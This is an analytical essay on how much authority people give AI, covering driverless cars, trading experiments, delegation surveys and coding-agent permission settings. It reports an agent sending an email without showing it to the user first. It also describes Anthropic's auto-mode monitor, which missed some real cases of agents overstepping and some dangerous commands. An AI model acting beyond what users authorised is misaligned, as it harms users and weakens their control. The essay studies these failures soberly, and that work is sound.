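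The hand-over rule shows why this is the worse deal. The passenger no longer has to check the driving (c in the rule) and can read or sleep. The Tesla owner has to keep checking for the whole journey, and takes the blame if a moment's inattention lets an error through. People are also very bad at watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and the name "Full Self-Driving" may encourage owners to watch less. Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*), but kept the old name in the US.

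Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Tesla now aims to offer unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only if the cars join its small robotaxi fleet and stay within that fleet's zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, may reach private buyers by the end of 2026, but they won't be able to use it (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*).

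Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat will not be criminally responsible for how a car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The government planned to bring the act fully into force in 2027. Until owners can choose not to supervise their cars, their supervision is not evidence that they want control. A Tesla owner who lets the car drive on 95% of trips might happily stop watching the road, but neither Tesla nor the law allows it.

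## Studies that offer the same AI as adviser and as agent

To study how people feel about authority itself, it would be better to keep the AI the same and change only its role. Comparing Waymo's passengers with Tesla's owners can't isolate those feelings, because the two groups use different machines under different laws. The trading game by Zhu and colleagues, which uses real money, comes close to changing only the role.

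### One model in three roles

In each game, three players hold chips of several colours. Each colour is worth a different, randomly assigned amount to each player, and nobody sees the others' values. On each turn one player proposes a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accept or decline. If both accept, the computer picks one of them at random to make the trade. The game ends after nine turns, and players earn a bonus based on the value they have gained.

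Because the researchers know what every chip is worth to each player, they can calculate the largest total gain a group could have made and score the group by the fraction it achieved. In an earlier experiment, 72 groups playing without AI scored 0.537 on average. They tended to propose small, even swaps, which look fair but miss some of the possible gains. In simulated games played only by the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average score was 0.595, slightly better than people's.

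Each of the 81 groups in the new experiment played three games, one for each of the AI's roles, in random order. The Advisor recommended a proposal or a reply and gave its reasons, and the player could submit it, change it or ignore it. The Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself. Players could read its reasoning but could not stop or alter the move, which puts the Delegate at level 7 of the ten levels of automation. On any turn, players could also choose not to use the AI.

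| Role | Players who would choose it for future games | Proposals on which players used it | Replies on which players used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44% | 55% | 29% |
| Coach | 15% | 43% | 27% |
| Delegate | 19% | 49% | 26% |

The Advisor led by 25 points in stated preference, but by only 6 points in use for proposals and 2 in use for replies. The lead in stated preference was larger partly because the survey asked for a single favourite, so a player who liked the Advisor slightly better but would happily use either was counted entirely towards the Advisor.

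Players who chose the Advisor praised both its ideas and the control it left them. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Those who chose the Delegate mostly wanted to save effort. The remaining 21% wanted no AI at all. One explained, "I feel I can make better decisions on my own." But as a group, those who refused the AI started out slightly less confident in their own play than everyone else, so overconfidence is an unlikely reason for their refusal. They also found the game less demanding, so the AI could save them less effort.

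In every role, players used the AI far less for replies than for proposals, and their use for replies fell as the game went on. A reply is only a yes or no, and a player can quickly work out whether a swap is worthwhile, so help saves little effort. Whether a move was a proposal or a reply seems to have affected players' use of the AI more than who had the final say.

### What the group gained when the AI acted

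Groups with access to the Delegate scored 0.084 higher than the earlier groups without AI, which would take them from about 0.54 to 0.62. Access to the Coach added 0.026 and access to the Advisor 0.006, both too small to distinguish from zero.

If the Delegate made no difference, a gap of 0.084 or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.033). But Zhu and colleagues tested three roles, which made it more likely that at least one would produce a low p-value by chance. They corrected for this by multiplying the lowest of the three p-values by three, which gives 0.10, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The Delegate may well have helped, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

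The estimate also seems too high. Results in games played entirely by the AI were only 0.058 above those of the human groups, and players with access to the Delegate used it for only half their proposals and a quarter of their replies. The standard error is 0.04, so luck is a simpler explanation than a mixture of people and AI doing better than either alone, though that is possible in principle. The groups without AI also came from a separate, earlier experiment, so some of the gap may come from differences between the two sets of players.

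Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate did better because people weakened the AI's proposals in the other two roles. The AI proposed swaps of 12 to 13 chips, compared with about 10 for people, and its swaps created more value when someone accepted them. Players who asked the Advisor for a proposal submitted it unchanged 71% of the time. When they changed it, they made the trade smaller 49% of the time and larger 37% of the time. The Coach had even less influence. Only about 30% of players changed their offer after hearing its comments, and players kept their first decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

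This dilution was real, but it can explain only a small part of the difference between the Advisor and the Delegate. The accepted trades show why:

| Role | Trades proposed with AI | Average joint gain | Trades proposed without AI | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 158 | 3.20 | 157 | 2.68 |
| Coach | 157 | 2.90 | 200 | 2.75 |
| Delegate | 160 | 3.29 | 186 | 3.11 |

Multiplying the number of trades by the average gain gives about 506 units of value from proposals made with AI in the Advisor games and 526 in the Delegate games, a difference of 20. Proposals that people made alone produced 420 units in the Advisor games and 578 in the Delegate games, a difference of 158. So nearly 90% of the Delegate's advantage over the Advisor came from trades that people proposed alone, and players editing the AI's advice can't have caused that part of the advantage.

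One explanation is that the Delegate's bold offers improved everyone's trading, but the Advisor games had almost as many good AI proposals, and the players' own proposals there were no better than usual. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that skilled bargainers may have preferred to play by hand when the only alternative was the Delegate. Players who never used the Delegate for a proposal gained slightly more than those who did. If so, the Delegate may have helped by replacing weaker bargainers while better ones kept playing by hand, a benefit that depends on some people refusing to delegate.

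The model's response time also favoured the Delegate. Each turn lasted 60 seconds, and the model took about 10 of them to respond. Players using the Advisor or the Coach then had to read the response and decide what to do in the time left, while the Delegate made its move directly. This time pressure probably lowered scores with the Advisor and the Coach, and it makes players' preference for the Advisor more impressive.

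The experiment can't show how much of that popularity comes from a taste for control, because the researchers deliberately did not tell players that the AI was better at the game than people. A player who chose the Advisor may have wanted to be in charge (k in the hand-over rule) or just to check the work of a system of unknown quality (e). For an individual player, access to the Delegate was worth an estimated 16% more than the average gain without AI, though this result isn't statistically significant either. That is close to the control premium of 8% to 15% in the quiz experiment, but the traders, unlike the quiz players, did not know what they were giving up.

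The experiment also cannot separate people who object to an AI acting from people who object to being unable to stop it. Zhu and colleagues propose a version in which the Delegate shows its move and makes it after a short wait unless the player cancels. Many of the Advisor's supporters might have accepted that, since many people adopted a forecasting model once they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles.

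### Doing the work and having the final say

A chip-trading game is an unfamiliar task with little at stake. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* instead reports a survey of 289 US adults about 45 everyday tasks, conducted between April and July 2026. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas such as travel, personal finance and mental health. For each task, the survey asked them to suppose that an AI could do all of it, and then to answer, "how much of the task would you want it to do?"

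Across all the tasks, 16% of answers were "None", 18% "A little", 26% "A moderate amount", 26% "A lot" and 15% "The entire amount". People were most willing to hand over communication (such as translation), where 25% of answers were "The entire amount", and travel, where 21% were. For mental health and emotional support, 10% of answers were "The entire amount" and 32% were "None". Opinions on personal finance were divided, with 17% of answers "The entire amount" and 19% "None".

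Trust in the AI for a particular task was by far the best predictor of how much of that task people wanted to automate. With the other answers held constant, a person who trusted the AI completely wanted about 1.9 points more automation, on a five-point scale, than a person who didn't trust it at all. A person extremely worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted only about 0.3 points less than a person with no such worry. Concern about privacy and general attitude to AI made no difference after controlling for the other answers.

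In the hand-over rule, trust is mostly a belief about e and fulfilment belongs in k, so these results suggest that doubts about performance matter more than the pleasure of doing things oneself. But the comparison somewhat favours trust, because "I trust an AI to do this" and "I want an AI to do this" are so similar that people would tend to answer them alike whatever their reasons.

The question also measured how much of the work people would hand over, which is different from how much authority they would give the AI. On average, respondents wanted the AI to take less than a leading role when they worked with it (2.65 out of 5). People who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want the AI to do less of it. They seem to have treated the AI's share of the work as separate from their own involvement.

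Their written answers suggest the same. About 48% of the answers the researchers could classify asked the AI to carry out the task, 66% asked for help or suggestions, and 26% asked for both. One person wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment", which is level 5. Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof of the cancellation, which is level 7.

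Only 8.8% of the answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person, much less than the paper's conclusion that people often favour substantial AI execution under human authority would suggest. The survey asked how the AI should perform the task and did not mention approval, so many people may have assumed that the AI would ask, while others may not have minded if it didn't. The 41% of answers that gave the AI "A lot" or "The entire amount" of a task therefore don't show that 41% supported letting it act alone.

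The respondents were also unusually keen on AI. All of them had used it before, and 62% felt positive about it. Even so, the median respondent would pay only $5 for a single automated travel task or $3 a month for a subscription, although travel was near the top of the list for automation. Some presumably expect such services to be free. But if the effort saved (c in the rule) is worth only a few dollars, a mild wish to stay in charge is enough to keep people from handing over the task.

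Park and colleagues asked about authority directly. For a quarrel with someone close, for instance, participants chose which adviser, if any, they would "consult on how to handle it" and which they would let "write and send your reply on your behalf". Refusals rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting.

Participants refused to let any adviser act about as often in choices about their own messages and apologies (37%) as in choices about other people, such as which job candidates should advance (40%). If they had objected mainly to machines making moral decisions, the difference should have been larger. They seem to have been reluctant to let an AI act in general. Part of the increase may come from the survey's layout, which put the questions about consulting and acting on the same screen and so invited different answers. Asking separate groups would be a stricter test.

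Participants also changed which adviser they preferred. Each had seen three advisers, all built from their own answers to a questionnaire about values. When choosing which one to ask about a dilemma, they most often (40% of choices) picked the one that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Perhaps people like an adviser that gives them something new to consider, since they can always ignore it. The preference disappeared when participants had to pick an adviser for a specific new task, even if they would only consult the AI on it. The change therefore does not show that people want disagreement from an adviser and obedience from an agent.

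### An email that went out unseen

People making hypothetical choices don't watch an agent act. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can edit files, run commands and send messages. None had used it before. After each task, the students rated how well the agent had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, on a scale from 1 to 5.

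| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student. All 20 students complained about this, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the job competently.

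So the regret followed an overstepped boundary more than an error, but the students had not stated that boundary. The task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted having told OpenClaw to send it and still thought that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The agent followed the instruction but did not do everything the student had expected, since people who ask an assistant to "write and send" something often assume they will see it first. Errors may also have contributed, because the email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks.

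Eight students made a milder version of the same complaint about the schedule. They were surprised that the agent had saved it as a new file on the computer, although the file was harmless.

A task's importance did not determine whether students wanted the agent to ask for approval. Submitting the wrong file could hurt a student's grade, yet students were least concerned about approval for that task, because the agent only named the file and left them to submit it. The email went to another person and could not be taken back. These features occurred together in one task, which always came second of the five, so their effects can't be separated from each other or from the effect of task order.

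Under the hand-over rule, a preview would also have been sensible for a student who placed no value on control. Reading a short email takes perhaps 20 seconds, so c is tiny, and no check can prevent the damage once the email has gone. Skipping the preview would be worthwhile only if the agent were nearly perfect. The students' reaction is therefore good evidence about which actions should trigger a permission prompt, but only weak evidence that people generally dislike machines that act. The students also knew that the email was going to a test account, and might have objected more strongly if a real professor had received it.

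### How wording changes the gap

Public surveys cover far more people than these studies, but their questions are rarely about the same thing. According to GovAI's review of such research, *What does the public think about AI*, the results depend heavily on how a question is framed, who answers it and when.

Survey answers are most lopsided when the questions are about AI making decisions about people. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let AI "make the final call without human supervision" about who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. About a third (34%) would let it assist with hiring decisions, and 26% with parole decisions. Depending on the decision, between 45% and 54% didn't want AI used at all. ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers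 find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) reports that 7% to 9% of New Jersey respondents thought AI should make such decisions.

The same national survey found that 72% of Americans had used a major AI tool, up from 50% in late 2024. People can use AI this widely and still distrust it, because somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has chosen to do so and can ignore the result, whereas a loan applicant would have no say in either the use of AI or the outcome. Like the experiments on parole and drone strikes, these questions are about what institutions should be allowed to do, so they provide little evidence of whether a person would let an agent book a flight.

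For *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI governance, asked more than a thousand people in many countries how AI should behave when it handles money, suggests medical actions or organises family logistics. About eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting, even if asking made them slower.

That wording makes the stakes high and the burden of being asked low. Respondents would probably have given a different answer about an agent that interrupts them ten times a day over groceries. Their other answers suggest they care a lot about what happens after a mistake. Three-quarters considered automatic refunds for financial errors caused by AI very important. Such refunds would reduce L. The participants aren't a cross-section of any country, and the Collective Intelligence Project describes a later round of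 the same series as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll.

The largest of these surveys, EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), covered 18,152 people in 23 markets. EY, a consultancy, advises companies on AI, so it benefits if its clients believe customers are ready for autonomous products. For each of ten situations, respondents chose between "Autonomous AI", "AI as an assistant" and "Would not use AI in this scenario". The table lists some of the results alongside those of the other studies.

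| Source and subject | Wording for advice | Wording for authority | Chose advice | Chose authority | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY, redeeming discounts | "AI as an assistant" | "Autonomous AI" | 45% | 36% | 9 points |
| EY, home security | "AI as an assistant" | "Autonomous AI" | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| EY, investment decisions | "AI as an assistant" | "Autonomous AI" | 53% | 14% | 39 points |
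| Zhu and colleagues, future trading games | Advisor | Delegate | 44% | 19% | 25 points |
| Park and colleagues, six tasks | "would you consult" | "would you let" it act "on your behalf" | 88% | 62% | 26 points |
| Rutgers, hiring | Assist "without making the final call" | "make the final call without human supervision" | 34% | Under 10% | Over 24 points |

The subject matters at least as much as the wording. EY used the same three answers throughout, but the difference ranged from 9 points for discounts to 39 for investments. One would expect this pattern if people were thinking about L, because a bad investment can cost the customer a great deal, while a discount that the software applies at the checkout can hardly hurt them.

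How the question is asked also determines what the difference means. Park's participants answered separately about consulting the AI and letting it act, so the same person could say yes to both. EY's respondents had to pick one answer, so the assistant's total excluded everyone who chose the autonomous version. With a question like EY's, the share who would accept advice but withhold authority is the share who picked the middle answer, which is 45% for discounts and 53% for investments, and 34% for hiring in the Rutgers survey. The comparable figure from Park and colleagues is about 26%.

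Counted this way, the gap is larger for discounts than for hiring, although the last column of the table suggests the opposite. Hiring looks different because about half of Americans reject both roles. The middle figure measures how many people accept advice but withhold authority, while the difference measures how much less popular agents are than assistants. Headlines about these surveys seldom make clear which of the two they are reporting.

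Wording is also a problem when surveys ask about past behaviour. EY reports that in the previous six months, 16% of respondents had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention, and 9% had used a self-driving vehicle or taxi. In Pew's survey, only 5% of Americans had ever ridden in a driverless car. EY's markets include China, which may account for some of the difference. Some respondents may also have counted cars that steer while a driver watches the road. If so, others may have counted an app that fills in a form as AI that acts for them.

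Few surveys tell people how good the AI is, so a refusal may reflect either doubts about its performance or a wish for human control. One exception is the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), in which most respondents would still want a human involved in reading medical scans even if the AI tool were proven more accurate. This seems to rule out poor performance as the reason, at least for patients who believe that average accuracy applies to them. But a human can be "involved" by checking the AI's reading, explaining it to the patient or overruling it, and only overruling it would take the final decision away from the more accurate reader.

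## Coding agents: from approving each action to approving by default

A coding agent is an AI agent that works on a software project by reading and editing its files and running commands. Programmers who use coding agents decide many times a day whether to let them act, and the software records their choices. Much of the published evidence comes from one product, Anthropic's Claude Code. It used to require approval for almost every action that could change something, but since August 2026 it has required approval much less often by default.

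### How a coding agent asks permission

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in a shop's checkout page. The agent can read the project's files freely, but under its original settings, as *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes them, it needed explicit approval to edit a file or run a command. These permission prompts put it at level 5 of the ten-level scale. The programmer can avoid the prompts in several ways:

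| Setting | What happens when the agent wants to run a command | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | It asks and waits | The user, every time |
| Standing permission | It runs the command if a saved rule covers it | The user, in advance |
| Sandbox | It runs the command in a closed-off area | The user, by setting the boundary |
| Prompts off | It runs the command | Nobody |
| Automatic review ("auto mode") | A second AI model allows or blocks it | The second model |

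All but the first setting give the agent authority to act, but the range of actions varies widely. A rule that lets it run a tool for tidying up code grants almost no authority, while one that lets it run any Python script grants nearly all of it, since a script can delete files or send them to a stranger.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the automatic review. Actions that only read go ahead unchecked, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review later. Most other actions go to the second model. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which could mislead it. It first judges each action quickly, leaning towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it has flagged. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,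 the approval prompts return.

In an early test, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of changes awaiting review, hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Similarly, the agent that sent an email the students hadn't seen interpreted their instruction more broadly than they did.

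### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers the period when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this as trust building steadily, but it could also arise because people who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. In a hypothetical group of 100 new users, 20 always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 15 of the 20 and 22 of the 80 become heavy users, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% of new users to about 41% of heavy users, without anyone changing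 their mind. Automatic approval also makes it easier to run many sessions, which would produce the same pattern. Following the same people over time would distinguish these explanations from growing trust.

Anthropic acknowledges that the default setting also matters. Everyone started with manual approval, so some of the rise may come from people who always wanted fewer prompts but took a while to change the setting.

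Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Anthropic suggests that people move from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. This makes sense, because someone who approves every action can refuse at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. But many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but it is weak evidence that they would have noticed a destructive command.

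*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who work on public projects and had agreed to log their use of coding agents. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and the figures on supervision cover only that agent. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns, and in about 46% they let it finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure.

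So these programmers mostly control the agent after it has acted, which they can do because code is easy to inspect and revise. This gives them real control, but it can't restore a deleted database. Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had reported that the agent asks more often than people interrupt it. The volunteers in the independent data are early adopters and may write clearer instructions, but the disagreement is a reason not to count on the agent to ask for help when it needs it.

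Among companies that build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were less involved in harder work. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. The drop suggests that people don't supervise most closely where mistakes are most likely, perhaps because a complex task has many more steps and approving all of them takes much more time.

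### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes from these data that models can handle more autonomy than they get in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang", and gives three arguments for this.

Anthropic argues that Claude Code users gave existing models more autonomy between late September 2025 and early January 2026. Over that period, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, whereas Anthropic would expect a jump with each release if better models had caused it.

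The second argument is a comparison of these run times with a test of ability. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. At that point, the longest turns lasted around 42 minutes and the median turn about 45 seconds. The third argument is that Anthropic's staff intervened less often over a period when the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

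As Anthropic says, METR's figure and the length of a turn are not directly comparable. METR's five hours is how long the task would take a person. An agent might do the same task in 20 minutes, so a 20-minute turn could already use the model's full ability. Many users may also have had no five-hour task to give the agent.

The 50% success rate is also a problem. An agent that fails half the time (e = 0.5 in the hand-over rule) can be worth trying on a long task if its failures are obvious and do little harm, but few people would say that it can "handle" that task unsupervised. What a model can handle depends on how many errors the user can tolerate, so the overhang may be large for a programmer building a toy website and absent for someone changing a payment system.

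Even leaving METR aside, the run times are hard to interpret. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter at roughly the same time. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of users and that people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If so, a change in users could also have contributed to the earlier increase in run times.

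Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses data from companies that run Claude Code, found less smooth growth. After Opus 4.7 came out in spring 2026, its longest turns rose above 150 minutes, then settled near 90, within the previous model's range of about 70 to 100. Jellyfish Research concludes that new models lengthen runs, but the lasting effect looks small, and the peak may only reflect people trying out the new model.

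A long run doesn't always contain much work, either. Jellyfish Research describes one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another that woke every ten minutes to check something. Such runs show that nobody felt a need to step in, but their length doesn't indicate how many decisions the agent made.

People who sell the models benefit from the idea that customers underuse them. The Decoder notes that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and OpenAI make similar arguments. Baumann and colleagues examined what agents produced and came close to the opposite conclusion, that autonomy is outpacing oversight. In 41% of the sessions they studied, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the programmer saved to the project. That share rose from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. This code introduced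 0.47 detectable security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for code written by people.

Other factors could explain that difference. People who let an agent write everything may have less experience, or may build the kinds of software where such flaws are common. The agents also may not have had authority to act, since the programmer may have approved every edit. Even so, light supervision lets through flaws that run times don't measure.

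Some overhang probably exists. Many users left the approval prompts on because that was the default, and it's unlikely that all of them ended up with the right amount of supervision by chance. But measuring the overhang would require giving the same model more latitude for randomly chosen users and comparing the results, including any damage, which neither Anthropic nor Jellyfish Research did.

### Why Anthropic changed the default

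On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that manual approval had stopped protecting people, and gives figures on how they used it:

| What users did | Share |
|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% of prompts |
| Rejected a plan | 39% of plans |
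| Had written a standing permission for commands | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Had turned prompts off, or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% of users |
| Started with prompts off | 25% of interactive sessions |

Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe, but thinks the 97% approval rate is high enough to suggest that many people click by reflex. The rate alone can't show that people approve without reading, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the agent's requests if 97% were harmless and sensible.

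It tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

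The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers stopped only 6 that the check would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the check alone, and 110 would still have got through. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed, so in this experiment, at least, human review added little protection against the check's mistakes.

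The hand-over rule shows how this weakens the case for approving each command. Suppose that one request in a thousand is dangerous, that a dangerous command costs the user $1,000, and that reading a prompt takes a programmer five seconds, worth about 8 cents. With no automatic check, a person who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands saves about 14 cents per prompt on average, so reading the prompts is just worthwhile. Anthropic reports that testers caught only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, which would reduce the saving to 5 cents. With an automatic check already in place, reading the prompts would save only about half a cent each. To keep approving commands, a user would then have to value the final say at more than 7 cents per prompt, or over $7 a day for 100 prompts.

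The 13.6% may not hold for programmers working on their own projects. The testers had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk, so L was close to zero for them. Programmers protecting a year of their own work would surely look harder. The decline within sessions, from about 17% to 5%, is more convincing evidence of fatigue, and it resembles the complacency researchers have found in people who monitor reliable machines. But the decline may partly reflect who answered the later prompts, if testers who clicked quickly got through more of them.

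The comparison is also with ordinary approval rather than careful approval. In its earlier article, Anthropic wrote that the check's 17% miss rate was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. But the announcement doesn't give the share of sessions flagged under each setting. If the system flagged automatic sessions 2.6 times as often, such actions would be equally common per session under both. Users also chose their own setting, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest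 work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

The same problem affects a claim about output. Among team and enterprise customers, people who used automatic review submitted about 25% more sets of changes for review. They may have been more productive to begin with, or have had work that an agent can do alone.

Simon Willison, an independent developer who writes about AI tools, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for confirmation don't make people safe. But he points out that the check still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. His reaction seems right, because Anthropic sells the product, produced nearly all the evidence for changing it, and gains when agents run longer. Still, the gap between the testers' 13.6% and the check's 89% is so large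 that the testers' indifference would have to explain a great deal of it for careful manual approval to do better.

### Plans and commands

Users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. A plan outlines how the agent would do a job, such as "rewrite the checkout page to use a new payment library", while a permission prompt covers one step, such as installing that library.

In terms of the four stages of automation, the agent selects what to do in the plan and carries it out through commands. The figures suggest that programmers care a lot about what the agent selects but are content to let it carry that out. The independent data fits this. Baumann and colleagues sorted users by how they dealt with the agent. The most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps to one goal and corrects the agent's work in detail.

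The difference can be explained without a taste for control, however. Reading a plan takes a minute and can prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction, and the programmer often knows things about the project that the agent doesn't. Plans are therefore more likely to be wrong than individual commands, and people are better at spotting their errors, so both e and d are higher. Even a user who doesn't value control should check the plan and approve most commands without checking them. Rejecting a plan is also an ordinary way to ask for a revision, and may only mean "yes, but use the old library".

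Whichever explanation is right, approving the plan is more valuable to people than approving each step. A product that asks once about the approach, and again only before something irreversible, would remove most interruptions while leaving people the decisions they contest. But a plan that looks sensible can still lead to a dangerous command that nobody foresaw, so the product needs another safeguard to catch such commands.

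### Does a default count as permission?

After the change, Claude Code had authority to run many commands, but it is less obvious that its users had granted it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that a developer can deliberately choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than letting the model's ability determine it. Here the developer clearly made that choice. People who had never chosen a setting saw a notice in the product, and their new sessions then started in auto mode. People who had chosen a different default might get one prompt asking whether to switch, and nothing changed for those who had fixed their setting. Anyone could switch back with a keystroke.

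A user who reads the notice and continues has consented in a reasonable sense, but one who dismisses it unread hasn't made a decision. The fact that sessions now run without prompts therefore doesn't prove that users trust the agent, just as the old prompts didn't prove that users didn't trust it.

Choices people made against the old default are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off, which somebody had to set. Of command-line users, 5% had written a rule that allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any script in languages such as Python, which is almost the same thing. These people gave the agent authority deliberately, or at least found the prompts annoying enough to get rid of them.

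Automatic review reduces the agent's authority for some users. Anthropic suspends the broadest standing permissions while auto mode is on, so if a programmer had allowed every Python script to run, a second model now checks what those scripts do. The new default gives the agent more freedom with cautious or passive users and less with many permissive ones.

In an update on 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same individual and team plans. Enterprise administrators were to get an email before it became the default for their organisations. Anthropic says it tested auto mode before the change, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. This leaves a gap in the evidence about tasks such as correspondence, because a sent letter can't be undone the way a code edit usually can.

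Anthropic did not say with the October update how many users saw the new default and went back to approving each action, or how many stayed with it. The share who switched back would be the best evidence about consent. If it was very small, users' old caution was probably mostly inertia, but a share as high as a third would mean that many people want to approve actions even when they have been told that a machine does it better.

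### What developers tell surveys

Developers describe themselves as more cautious than the usage data might suggest. The programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals for *Agents on a leash* (2026). Of the respondents, 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making unapproved changes to their systems. The survey ran in late April, before Anthropic changed its default.

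These answers can be consistent with the usage data because the survey measures the share of people, while the 25% figure is a share of sessions. If everyone ran the same number of sessions and the other 37% of people turned prompts off in two-thirds of theirs, about 25% of all sessions would run without prompts. A programmer who turns off the prompts but watches the screen, or reads all the code before saving it, could also honestly answer "never" because the survey's wording was "entirely on autopilot".

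Concerns about agents fell as their use rose. Between the 2025 survey and this one, the share of respondents who used agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. The share who strongly agreed that accuracy was a barrier fell from 57% to 47%, and the share for security fell from 56% to 44%. One would expect this if doubts about performance were holding people back and agents were improving. However, the two surveys reached different people, and nearly half of respondents still had strong doubts about accuracy.

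Teams that build AI products report a similar mixture. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), from the investment firm Amplify Partners, found that 89% of teams using agents let them write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Meyers (2026) reports in *85% Reject an AI Boss* that 65% allowed this only with a person in the loop, while 25% gave agents full autonomy. Human approval was the most common way to control agents, and 73% of teams used it.

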